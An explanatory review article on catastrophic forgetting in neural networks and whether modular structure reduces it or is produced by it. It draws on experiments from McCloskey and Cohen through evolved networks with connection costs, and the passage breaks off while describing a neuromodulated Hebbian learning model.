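# Catastrophic forgetting and the emergence of modular structure in neural networks

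## What are catastrophic interference and modularity?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network learns something new. Psychologists who modelled human memory with such networks encountered it in the late 1980s and called it catastrophic interference. The problem has persisted through several generations of networks, and the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost entirely lacking the human ability to learn new skills while keeping old ones.

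Many proposed solutions to catastrophic forgetting rely on modularity, the division of a network into parts that work more or less independently. A network that kept each task in a separate part could learn a new task without changing the parts that store old ones. Some researchers also suggest that the risk of forgetting causes networks, including brains, to become modular.

The literature uses "interference" and "forgetting" almost as synonyms, but it is useful to distinguish them. Interference occurs when learning one task changes weights that another task relies on. Forgetting is the measured drop in performance on the old task, and retention is the performance that remains.

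### Weights, gradient steps and the order of training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight. To get its own activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Input units receive the problem and output units give the answer. The hidden units in between compute intermediate features that nobody specifies in advance. The network stores everything it learns in its weights.

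A new network has random weights and produces nonsense. To train it, a researcher presents an example, and a formula called the loss measures the error of the network's answer as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. A gradient step shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the calculation uses only the current examples, the step can change weights that an earlier task relied on.

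The order of training matters. In interleaved training, examples of all tasks are mixed at random, and the weights reach values that work tolerably well for every task. In sequential training, the network learns one task at a time, without the data from earlier tasks. Large models today are trained broadly in sequence. Pretraining uses a huge and varied body of data (a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text), and fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as pretraining, with the same kind of gradient step.

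### What McCloskey and Cohen found

The experiment that gave catastrophic interference its name used simple addition problems. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) built a small network, which *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes in detail. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and every unit in one layer fed every unit in the next. Each digit of a problem switched on three neighbouring input units, and consecutive digits, such as 1 and 2, shared two of their three, so the input for 1 + 3 was much like the input for 2 + 3.

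McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes, then on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that performance on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the decline further, to 20% within the first five learning trials, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth.

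A lack of capacity can't explain this forgetting. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on addition problems drawn at random from the full set, it learned them all. Some set of weights could therefore solve both the ones and the twos, but training on the twos alone did not produce one.

In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the old pairs. A second network that McCloskey and Cohen built to imitate this experiment lost the old pairs abruptly, so they thought the problem was serious for anyone who wanted to use such networks as models of memory.

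Hetherington and Seidenberg reran the addition experiment and saw much the same collapse. With two sets of 16 facts that did not overlap, the average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. To test whether the ones had really gone, they retrained the network on them together with a new set of "threes". The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five. The two sets were equally hard for a control network that learned both from scratch, so the head start must have come from traces left in the weights.

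Psychologists call this effect savings. It means that a network can score near zero on an old task while its weights still hold much of what it learned. French notes, however, that later work found deeper forgetting in some cases, and he describes a parallel in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, showed no sign of savings when the interval went back to 40. Rats that had learned both intervals together switched between them quickly.

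French traces catastrophic interference to the single set of shared weights. Sharing also gives these networks their most useful properties, since a network that stores many examples in the same weights can generalize to new ones and cope with damaged input. Any case for modules therefore has to consider that a network may lose these properties if the sharing is simply stopped, and in particular may lose transfer, the help that learning one task gives to another.

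### Three senses of "modular"

Researchers call a network modular based on its wiring, what its units do, or the geometry of its activity. These kinds of modularity often occur together, but assuming that they must causes much confusion.

Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Functional specialization is the degree to which a group of units matters for some tasks and not for others. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, give an example from macaques that sorted pictures of animals under two schemes. Of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex, 29% were active under only one scheme and 2% under both.

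A task subspace is the set of directions in which a network's hidden activity varies during a task. If each hidden unit has its own axis, the activity of the whole network at any moment is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. As the network processes a task's examples, the point usually moves in only some of the possible directions. For example, a network might have two hidden units that rise and fall together in task A and move in opposite directions in task B. On a plot of one unit against the other, task A runs along one diagonal and task B along the other, so their subspaces are separate. The sum of the two activities changes only in task A, and the difference changes only in task B. A later layer can therefore read out either task without interference from the other, even though both units contribute equally to both tasks.

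If two tasks use entirely different units, their subspaces must be perpendicular. But perpendicular subspaces can also share units, as the two-unit example shows. Flesch and colleagues report perpendicular coding in a task where people decided whether to plant a tree based on leaf density in one garden and branch density in another. Networks trained from small initial weights on a simplified version of the task coded the two relevant features on perpendicular planes, and brain scans of the participants suggested a similar arrangement in parietal and prefrontal cortex. Because such scans pool the activity of many neurons, they can't establish whether separate cells coded the two features.

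A network can also have modular wiring and hardly any specialization. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network out of two densely wired halves of 100 units each and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Ideally, each half would recognize its own digit and pass on one bit, odd or even. The networks divided the work this way only when there were very few connections between the halves. With about 18% of the possible cross-connections in place, some 1,800 in each direction, the wiring still counts as strongly modular, yet the halves showed little or no specialization. By two of the three measures used, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible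 cross-connections were in place. In follow-up work with halves of 25 units, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialization in networks that most researchers would call very modular. These are toy networks with one kind of task, but they are enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialized function.

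Conversely, units can specialize by task even when the wiring has no separate groups. For example, in a network where every hidden unit connects to every other, a strong enough task signal could silence one half of the units during task A and the other half during task B. Each unit would then serve only one task.

A network may also work without any visible division among its units. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) discusses networks that must report one feature of a stimulus in one context and a different feature in another. If its initial output weights are strong, such a network learns in the "lazy regime", where the hidden features stay near their random starting values and training effectively changes only the readout. Its units then respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Recordings from monkeys performing this type of task also showed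 highly mixed responses with no apparent modules.

### How to measure them

For wiring, the usual measure is the modularity score Q, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Take a network with m connections, already divided into groups. For each group let L be the number of connections inside it and D the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. Then

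Q = the sum, over all groups, of L/m − (D/2m)².

The squared term is roughly the share of connections that would have both ends in the group by chance, if we cut every connection in half and rejoined the 2m loose ends at random.

For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three inside each triangle. Each triangle has half of all the connection ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. If all six nodes are connected to one another and the split stays the same, there are fifteen connections but still only three inside each half, so Q = 2 × (3/15 − 1/4) = −0.10. The score is negative because the halves contain fewer connections than expected by chance.

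Whether a score is high depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021) note that g groups of equal size can score at most 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. Their networks scored 0.35 when specialization was still negligible, almost exactly the score of the two triangles.

Q also tends to rise as a network gets sparser, whether or not the network has meaningful modules. A plain chain of six nodes, cut in the middle, scores 2 × (2/5 − 1/4) = 0.30. A ring of 100 nodes cut into ten equal arcs scores 0.80, even though all its nodes occupy equivalent positions. Researchers seldom know the groups in advance, so they use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q, and this search will find a high-scoring division of a random network too. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of random networks that have the same number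 of connections.

Q is also difficult to apply to trained networks, because their weights differ in strength and can be negative. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, apply Q to the absolute values of the weights. This is reasonable, but it counts inhibitory connections the same way as excitatory ones, so two groups that stay separate by strongly inhibiting each other will look less modular because of that inhibition.

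Fractional task variance compares how much a single unit's activity varies in two tasks. It is defined as (V1 − V2)/(V1 + V2), where V1 is the variance of the unit's activity across the stimuli of task 1 and V2 is the same for task 2. A unit with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. A unit that varies equally in both tasks scores 0, and one that varies in only one task scores 1 if that is task 1 or −1 if it is task 2. If the scores of all units cluster near 1 and −1, the network uses largely separate units for the two tasks, while a single cluster around 0 means that the tasks share units.

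The ratio ignores the absolute size of the variances. A nearly silent unit with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also scores 0.8, so researchers leave out units that are inactive in both tasks. A unit that stays on at a constant level throughout a task has no variance in that task, even if the network would fail the task without it. In the two-unit example above, both units score exactly 0 although the two tasks lie on perpendicular lines.

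Researchers have to interfere with units to find out what they do, rather than just what their activity correlates with. A lesion test switches off a group of units and records which tasks fail. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if a necessary sub-task resides in one group of neurons, the network should perform worse without that group. The strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which removing one group impairs task A but not B, and removing another impairs B but not A. Since removing any large group may do harm, a fair test also removes random groups of the same size for comparison.

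Lesions can still mislead when two groups each hold a full copy of the same skill. Switching off either one does no damage, so a researcher who lesions them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Béna and Goodman (2025) cite work showing that conclusions from single lesions, including double dissociations, can be biased.

The lesion test works on directions as well as units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back into one another) of 256 units. It erases the activity in a subspace while the network is running and measures the loss of accuracy on two tasks. An index of double dissociation is positive only if each erasure hurts its own task more than the other, and approaches 1 when the separation is perfect. In the two-unit example, switching off either unit would damage both tasks, because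 both tasks would then move the remaining unit along the same line. Erasing the activity along one diagonal would remove one task and leave the other untouched.

The angle between subspaces is easier to obtain, since it requires only recorded activity. If each task uses a single direction, and u and v are unit vectors along those directions, the cosine of the angle is the absolute value of their dot product. For the two diagonals the dot product is zero, so the angle is 90 degrees. When each task uses several directions, the first angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is between the next closest pair at right angles to those, and so on, which gives a list of angles.

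An angle near 90 degrees is unremarkable in a large network, because even random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/16, an angle of more than 86 degrees. The angle also doesn't measure how much activity runs along each direction, or whether the rest of the network uses it.

### Two claims about modules and forgetting

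If modules reduce forgetting, then of two networks that learn the same tasks one after another, the more modular one should retain more. A network with modular wiring usually has fewer connections, so a fair test should compare it with a network that has equally few. Otherwise, the effects of sparsity and modularity may be confused. The test should also measure performance on both the old and new tasks, because a network that barely learns anything new will also forget very little.

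A claim in the opposite causal direction is that the threat of forgetting during training produces modules. Wu and Gu list avoiding forgetting among three previously proposed origins of modularity, along with goals that vary in a modular way and pressure to limit wiring. A test has to start with networks that have no modules, train some on the tasks in sequence and others on the same tasks interleaved, and check whether the order alone affects how modular they become. If the experiment also penalizes connections, as some experiments with simulated evolution do, the penalty may produce the modules instead.

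Either claim could be true without the other. Modules might protect old skills very well yet never arise under ordinary gradient steps, which are based on the loss on the current examples, because preserving an unused skill does not lower that loss. Sequential training might also produce visible groups in a network that do nothing for retention. An engineer who builds the modules in by hand can test whether they protect old skills, but not whether forgetting would have produced them.

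## Why does a new task overwrite an old one, and what does separation change?

We can use basic calculus to work out how much a gradient step on a new task harms an old one, and what dividing the network into modules would have to do to prevent that harm.

### Slope and curvature

Let g_A be the gradient of task A's loss, the list of slopes that backpropagation calculates, one for each weight. Let g_B be the same for task B. A gradient step on B changes the weights by −ηg_B, where the step size η is a small positive number. If the step is small enough, the effect on A is the slope for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights:

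change in A's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

When the dot product of the two tasks' gradients is positive, a training step on B also lowers A's loss. When it is negative, the step raises A's loss, which is interference. When the gradients have no weights in common, the dot product is zero and A's loss does not change.

In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) compared the alignment of the two tasks' gradients with measured forgetting in simulated electrical circuits. In these circuits, gradient descent adjusts the conductances of resistors instead of weights. The voltages at two nodes are the input, and the voltage at a third is the answer. Task A required an answer of 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The second task kept these inputs but had new targets, most of them random. Circuits forgot less when the two gradients were initially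 more aligned (a correlation of −0.69). The targets alone predicted forgetting better, with a correlation of −0.94 between forgetting and the new target for (1, 0) minus the new target for (0, 1). The gradients' weaker correlation is unsurprising, because a gradient describes only the next small step and training takes hundreds of steps.

The formula has a gap when the network has fully learned A. A's loss is then at the bottom of a valley, where every slope is zero, so the predicted harm is zero too. What matters at that point is how steeply the valley curves. Let d be the total change in the weights during training on B, and let H be the table of second derivatives of A's loss, which records how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. Then

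change in A's loss ≈ ½ d′Hd

The quantity d′Hd is the sum of the entries of H, each multiplied by the changes in the two weights it refers to. The harm grows with the square of the distance moved, and it also depends on the direction. Moving along the flat floor of the valley does no harm, while moving the same distance up a steep side can ruin performance on the task.

If the weights that B changes have no effect on A, their entries in g_A and H are all zero, and both terms vanish. This is the mathematical case for modules. But modules are only one way to protect A. Training on B can also change weights that A uses without harming A, as long as the weights move along the valley floor of A's loss.

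### An example with three hidden units

Consider a network whose output is a weighted sum of three hidden units. Training changes only the three output weights, and the loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, which activates the units as (1, 1, 0) and has target 1. Starting with all weights at zero, gradient descent raises the first two equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives an output of 1.

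Task B activates (0, 1, 1) and has target −1. The second unit gained a weight of 0.5 in task A, so B's output starts at 0.5, which is 1.5 too high. Each step lowers the weights of the two active units by the same amount, and the output reaches −1 when both have dropped by 0.75. The weights are now (0.5, −0.25, −0.75), and A's output has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

The curvature formula gives the same answer. H has a 1 for every pairing of the first two units and 0 everywhere else, and d is (0, −0.75, −0.75), so ½ d′Hd = ½ × 0.75² = 0.28, which is the loss from A's error of 0.75. The slope formula predicts no damage from the first step on B, because A's gradient is zero at that point, but it does predict damage from the later steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers A's output to 0.85. A's gradient is then (−0.15, −0.15, 0) and B's is (0, 1.2, 1.2). Their dot product is −0.18, so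 the slope formula predicts that the next step on B will increase A's loss.

The network can solve both tasks with the weights (1, 0, −1), and interleaved training from zero leads to them. The shared unit's weight is zero, so each task uses only its own unit. Sequential training misses this solution because training on A puts half the weight on the shared unit before training on B begins.

Now suppose B activates only the third unit. Training on B moves that unit's weight from 0 to −1, and A's output stays at 1. B could also share units with A without changing A's output. If B's activity were (1, −1, 0), training on it would end at the weights (0, 1, 0), which give 1 for A and −1 for B. Both tasks use the first two units, but their activity patterns are perpendicular.

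Separation has a disadvantage if B's target is 1 instead of −1. With the shared unit, B's output is already 0.5, halfway to the target, before any training on B, whereas with separate units it starts at 0. But sharing still disrupts A, because raising B's output from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.25 to both the second and third weights, which makes A's output overshoot to 1.25.

### Similar inputs and similar answers

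Let a be the overlap between the two tasks' hidden activities, measured as the cosine of the angle between them (0.5 in the example), and let t be B's target. After training on A, B's output is a, so its error is t − a. Correcting that error moves A's output by a(t − a), which gives the numbers above.

If the two tasks have the same target, t = 1, the harm is a(1 − a). This is zero when the tasks have nothing in common, because B's corrections don't affect A, and when they are identical, because B needs no correction. It is largest at a = 1/2. If B's target is −1, the harm is a(1 + a), which keeps growing with the overlap. Ibrahim's circuits fit this second pattern. Their inputs never changed, and forgetting rose steadily as the targets moved towards a full reversal.

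Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived general formulas for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. In this model a is the correlation between the input features of the two tasks, and b is the correlation between their readouts, the mappings from features to answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect performance and 0 is that of an untrained network,

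transfer to B = a(2b − a)

retention of A = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

The single-example rule gives the same formulas if one squares the errors and averages over targets that have correlation b with A's. Some values:

| Features (a) | Readouts (b) | Transfer to B | Retention of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

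Performance is worst in the bottom row, where familiar inputs now need unrelated answers. The network does worse than an untrained one on task B before training on it, and on task A after training on B. New inputs with familiar answers do almost no harm. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a nonlinear network that learned handwritten digits, and points out that a popular test of forgetting, which shuffles image pixels between tasks, is an example of this milder case.

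In these formulas, the dip at intermediate similarity is small and exists only when b is above about 0.94. Below that, retention just falls as the features become more alike. So intermediate similarity can't always be the worst case when tasks share weights.

It applies more strongly to networks that also learn their hidden features. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a "student" network to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks in turn. Each teacher defines a task, so the experimenter can set the similarity of the tasks exactly. The student had two hidden units and each teacher had one, so the student had enough capacity for both tasks. It also had a separate output layer for each task, so the tasks shared only the weights into the hidden units. Forgetting was mild when the teachers' input weights were perpendicular or identical, and worst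 at intermediate similarity. With identical teachers, the student forgot quickly just after the switch but then recovered.

Similarity between the teachers also had a mixed effect on learning the new task. It sped up learning at first, but students with similar teachers later got stuck on a plateau, and only those with nearly perpendicular teachers went on to learn the second task properly. A student with random initial weights would have learned it without trouble, so the weights learned on the first task were a worse starting point than random ones.

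*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up paper by Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), examines why forgetting should be worst when tasks are somewhat similar. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. After the first task, one of the student's hidden units has specialized in it and the other is almost inactive. If the second task is very different, training mostly activates the spare unit and leaves the specialist alone. If the task is the same, training re-uses the specialist, which already fits it. If the task is somewhat similar, training turns the specialist part of the way toward it and uses the spare unit to make up the difference. The more alike the tasks were, the faster the specialist moved after the switch, but the less completely re-using it would have harmed performance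 on the old task. Forgetting depends on both the movement and the harm it does, and both are substantial only at intermediate similarity.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The first task depended mostly on one or two hidden units. By switching off units one at a time, they found that the more similar the two tasks were, the more they tended to depend on the same units. They left open how far the explanation extends, and suggested that in other networks the choice between re-use and activation may apply to clusters of units.

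When the second task is very different from the first, the student network ends up with one unit for each task, a small case of functional specialization that nobody designed. The separation arises because the tasks are dissimilar and an idle unit is available. The threat of forgetting doesn't cause it, since the gradient for the second task contains nothing about the first.

### Separating activity, weights or directions

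One way to separate tasks is gating. Hiratani considers a network that switches on a random fraction α of its input units for each task. This shrinks the overlap between the tasks from a to αa, and the same formulas apply. As α approaches 0, retention approaches 1 and transfer approaches 0. For tasks of unknown similarity, with a and b equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, average transfer is highest when three quarters of the units are on. The formulas then give an average retention of about 0.85, compared with 0.72 without gating. Moderate gating therefore improves both transfer and retention on average, because it removes some misleading overlap, but near-perfect retention requires giving up most of the transfer.

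Hiratani partly avoids this trade-off by first running the network on task B with task A's units switched on. The worse the network performs, the more likely it is to draw a new set of units. This improved average transfer and reduced retention fairly little.

Gating learning instead of activity had no effect on transfer or retention in Hiratani's model. When only the weights from a random subset of inputs could change during a task, both stayed the same whatever the size of the subset. The three-unit example suggests why. Freezing weights helps only if they are the ones that A needs. If B may change only the third weight, A's output stays at 1. If B may change only the second, that weight has to fall to −1 and A's output drops to −0.5. The average of the two outputs is 0.25, the same as with no restriction.

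Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to pick out those weights. During training on B it adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × the sum, over all weights, of F × (change in the weight since the end of task A)²

F is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's answers on A are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is much like ½ d′Hd, except that it ignores how changes in two weights can add up or cancel. In the student-teacher experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to stop re-use made nearly all the learning curves alike, however similar the tasks were. The student learned the second task as if it were using a fresh unit.

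They also tried replay, mixing examples from the first teacher into the second phase. This worked far better than EWC when the tasks were perpendicular or identical, but did worse when they were partly similar. In those cases, even retraining the student on both tasks from scratch worked better than replay that started from the old solution.

A penalty that includes the interactions between weights can do better than EWC. In Hiratani's linear model, it restricts only weight changes that alter the network's answers on task A. Retention is almost perfect, with no loss of transfer, as long as the network has many spare input dimensions and the two tasks don't have identical features. No unit or weight is reserved for one task, so the tasks are separated only by directions in weight space. The version of the penalty that treats each weight separately was much less reliable in the linear model,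 but it came close to the full version in the network that learned digits.

No penalty helps if the tasks contradict each other and the input doesn't indicate which one applies. When Ibrahim trained circuits on a task and then its exact reversal, a strong pull towards the old conductances cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036. But the loss on the new task rose from 0.192 to 0.456, so forgetting fell mainly because the circuits hardly learned the new task.

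### Transfer and forgetting in people

*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compares people and linear networks on the same two tasks. The 305 participants learned where on a ring six imaginary plants live in summer and in winter. In task A, a fixed rule linked the seasons. For example, every plant's winter home might be 120° clockwise from its summer home. Task B had six new plants, and its rule was the same for 103 people, shifted by 30° for 101 ("Near") and by 180° for 101 ("Far"). After 120 trials of each task, participants returned to task A's plants for another 120 trials, with no feedback on their winter answers. A separate network with 50 hidden units followed each person's schedule, repeated 100 times per task.

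People and networks both did better at the start of task B when its rule was similar to task A's (the Near group) than when it was less similar (the Far group). People's accuracy fell more at the switch in the Far group than in the Near group, by 0.13 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval). When task A returned, the Near networks applied rule B to its plants, while the Far networks went back to rule A. People showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Among those who had learned task B, the estimated probability of using rule B on task A's plants was 8 to 31 percentage points higher in the Near group than in the Far group.

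Holton and colleagues call this probability "interference". It measures behaviour, so it is closer to forgetting, but it shows which rule a person used, not how wrong the answer was. Someone in the Near group who switches completely to rule B is off by only 30°, while the same switch in the Far group would produce an error of 180°, the largest possible.

Every plant had its own input unit, so training on B left the input weights for A's plants unchanged. The forgetting came entirely from changes to the shared readout. In the Near networks, the hidden activity for both sets of plants lay in the same plane (an angle of 0°), so correcting the winter answers for new plants also changed them for old ones. In the Far networks, the planes were perpendicular (90°), so the readout could change for one set without affecting the other.

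For these networks, a task shifted by 180° is unrelated to the original, though it may sound like the most direct conflict. If a plant from each task has the same summer home, their summer coordinates agree and their winter coordinates are opposite, so the dot product of the two complete answers is 1 − 1 = 0. The dot product is also zero for any other pair with one plant from each task. Ibrahim's reversed task, by contrast, required opposite answers to the same inputs.

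At the retest, 38 people in the Near group mostly used rule B ("lumpers") and 42 mostly used rule A ("splitters"). The lumpers had lost less accuracy at the switch to task B (0.06 against 0.21) and were better at applying rule A to a plant whose winter home they had never seen (0.81 against 0.69). But the splitters had not simply paid less attention, since they remembered individual summer homes better (0.67 against 0.60) and were more often right about which half of the experiment a plant came from (90% against 76%).

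Holton and colleagues reproduced most of this contrast in networks by varying only the size of the initial input weights. Small initial weights put a network in the rich regime, where training reshapes the hidden features to suit the task. These networks used rule B on the old plants with a probability of 1.0, and their two task planes were 0.5° apart. Large initial weights put a network in the lazy regime. These networks used rule B on the old plants with a probability of 0.20, and their task planes were 75° apart, but their accuracy on the plant without winter feedback was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the rich networks. The lazy networks behaved more like the splitters than any other networks in the study, including modular ones. The study recorded only behaviour, so it is unknown whether the splitters' brains keep the tasks in separate subspaces.

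In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity and found that people learned two tasks less easily when the tasks were similar. Participants decided whether a seed would grow or die. For one seed, the answer depended on the amounts of sun and water, shown by the opacity of two symbols. For the other, it depended on the seed's position on a map. Every trial showed both kinds of information, so participants had to use the seed to tell which kind mattered. The two tasks had the same rule for 27 people, while for another 27 the rule of one task was rotated relative to the other. Training accuracy was 0.604 with the same rule and 0.666 with different rules. In a later test the gap was no longer statistically significant, and the groups did equally well on new examples.

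The recordings used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. During training, people who had the same rule for both tasks showed similar activity patterns for corresponding points in the two tasks. By the test, these patterns had become anticorrelated, as in the other group. Menghi and colleagues reproduced the difference in learning speed with a network of 100 hidden units, but only when the input features of the two tasks partly overlapped. The rules made no difference when the features were perpendicular. When the features were identical, networks with the same rule for both tasks learned much faster because they could ignore the seed and treat the tasks as one.

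Training in this experiment was interleaved, so it provides evidence of interference but not of forgetting. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training may also explain why similarity slowed their participants down but gave Holton's a head start. Work reviewed by Flesch and colleagues offers some support for this, since people learned two rules for judging trees better when the rules were taught in separate blocks than when they were interleaved. But another difference between the experiments could matter as much. Menghi's participants had to ignore the other task's features on every trial, whereas Holton's never saw plants from both tasks in the same phase.

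## Do evolved networks forget less when they are modular?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights but usually doesn't change its wiring. Simulated evolution can change both, so researchers have used it to test whether modules arise without a designer and whether they protect old skills. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, found that networks evolved with a penalty on connections were more modular, learned faster and forgot a smaller share of what they had learned. The paper did not show that the modules separated the two tasks.

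An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. Networks with higher scores tend to leave more offspring, which are copies with small random mutations. In these experiments, a mutation can add a connection, remove one, or change a weight. The cycle repeats for thousands of generations.

### How modules evolve

Networks evolved towards a single fixed goal usually lack modules. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, note that even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that raise its score and reduce its modularity.

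In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved modular networks by repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. One goal was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, and another replaced the AND with OR. The networks evolved a module for each subproblem, so after each switch, only the connections between modules had to change. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

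The goals in these simulations follow one another, much like tasks in sequential training. But the networks do not learn during their lifetimes, and nothing rewards them for keeping an old solution. Modular networks do well because their descendants adapt faster to the next goal.

Changing goals do not always produce modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found a strong effect only at some rates of change. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of settings. Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010) found that HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a compact description of a network instead of each connection separately, failed to produce modular networks even for problems where modules should help.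 Performance improved when they imposed modules by hand.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed a simpler cause of modularity. Connections in a brain take material and energy to build and maintain, so natural selection should favour networks that need less wiring. To imitate this, they gave each network a connection cost, equal to the total squared length of its connections. They always selected networks for performance, and a quarter of the time they also selected for a low connection cost.

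Their networks took input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained an "object", meaning one of a fixed set of patterns. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. Clune and colleagues then divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. The left and right inputs fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The cost did not hurt performance, since the median network was right 100% of the time with it and 98% of the time without it.

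To understand this result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks at many combinations performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone gives modular networks no advantage. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

A connection cost also raised Q on a problem without separable parts, detecting whether any four pixels were on, though by less than on the modular problem. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs also tended to have a higher Q, regardless of performance. A rise in Q under a connection cost may therefore partly reflect sparse wiring, and the split between left and right inputs is better evidence of useful modules.

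Later simulations support the link between sparse wiring and modules. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) again obtained modular networks by imposing a connection cost, and these networks were also hierarchical. An explicit cost may not be necessary. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* describes a model in which mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number instead of adding to it. Strengths near zero then tend to stay there, which makes the network sparse, and also modular if the goal has separate parts.

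### Learning what to eat in summer and winter

The retina networks did not learn during their lives, so they had nothing to forget. Ellefsen and colleagues combined the connection cost with lifetime learning.

In the simulation, each network controls an animal that decides whether to eat or ignore food. Summer has four food items and winter has four different ones, and half of each set is poisonous. Every day the animal encounters each of the season's four items once, in random order. A season lasts five days, and the animal lives for three years, each with one summer and one winter. The simulation chooses the poisonous items at random for each lifetime, so evolution can't build the answers into the network. The poisonous items stay the same within a lifetime, so an animal that remembers last summer's poisons does not have to taste them again. An animal that eats everything or nothing scores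 0.5, and one that eats every nutritious item and no poisonous ones scores 1.

The network has ten inputs. Eight identify the food items, and the other two signal reward when the animal has eaten something nutritious or punishment when it has eaten something poisonous. Three hidden layers of 10, 4 and 2 units lead to a single output, and the animal eats if the output is positive.

The networks learn by a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. In brains, chemicals called neuromodulators can control where and when such learning happens. The model imitates this with modulatory units, whose signals control learning in the connections that lead into other units. The rule for a connection from unit j to unit i is

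change in weight = η × m × a_i × a_j

where a_i and a_j are the activities of the two units and η is a fixed learning rate of 0.04. The number m is the combined modulatory signal to unit i, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. If m is zero, none of the connections into unit i change. A positive m applies Hebb's rule, and a negative m reverses it.

Suppose an animal eats a nutritious berry while a unit that responds to that berry is active. If the reward signal makes m positive at the output, the connection from the berry unit to the output grows stronger and the animal becomes more likely to eat that berry again. Punishment could make m negative and weaken the connection.

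Neuromodulation therefore gates learning. In Hiratani's model, gating learning in a random subset of inputs did not improve retention. Here evolution can determine which connections are gated, so a network could in principle learn in a summer module without changing a winter module.

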